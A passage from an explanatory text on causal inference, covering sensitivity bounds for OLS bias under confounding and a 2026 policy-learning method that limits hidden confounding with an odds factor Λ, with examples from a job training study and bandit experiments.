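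### Systems without a credible instrument

If no instrument survives these checks, a team can report how far confounding of a given strength could move its conclusions. For a single feature on randomly assigned rounds, the OLS bias can be written as

[ρ / √(1 − ρ²)] × (standard deviation of the OLS residuals / standard deviation of the feature),

where ρ is the correlation between the feature and the shock. In the four-case example, the second factor is 0.5 and the OLS slope is 1.5. Assuming that ρ is between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a range of about 1.21 to 1.79, which misses the true slope of 1 because the actual correlation is 0.71. A limit of 0.75 gives 0.93 to 2.07. The range is only as reliable as the assumed limit, so the team should show results for several.

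*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, suited to data in which people chose the treatment for reasons nobody recorded. Its model assumes that hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of treatment based on recorded features by at most Λ, a number the user sets. With Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Λ = 2, someone whose recorded features imply a 50% chance of treatment has a true chance of between one third and two thirds. The method then picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome within these limits.

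To choose Λ, Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded feature in turn and see how much the estimated odds change. This assumes that the hidden factors matter about as much as the recorded ones. In their study of a US job training programme, a method that ignored hidden confounding recommended training for almost everyone. As Λ rose, their method recommended it for fewer people, favouring those with more education but lower previous earnings.

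These bounds can help with historical records, or when people ignore an algorithm's recommendations. The bounds are unnecessary for a bandit's own choice of arm, because that choice depends only on recorded data and known randomisation. They also do not address an endogenous feature such as age in the news example.
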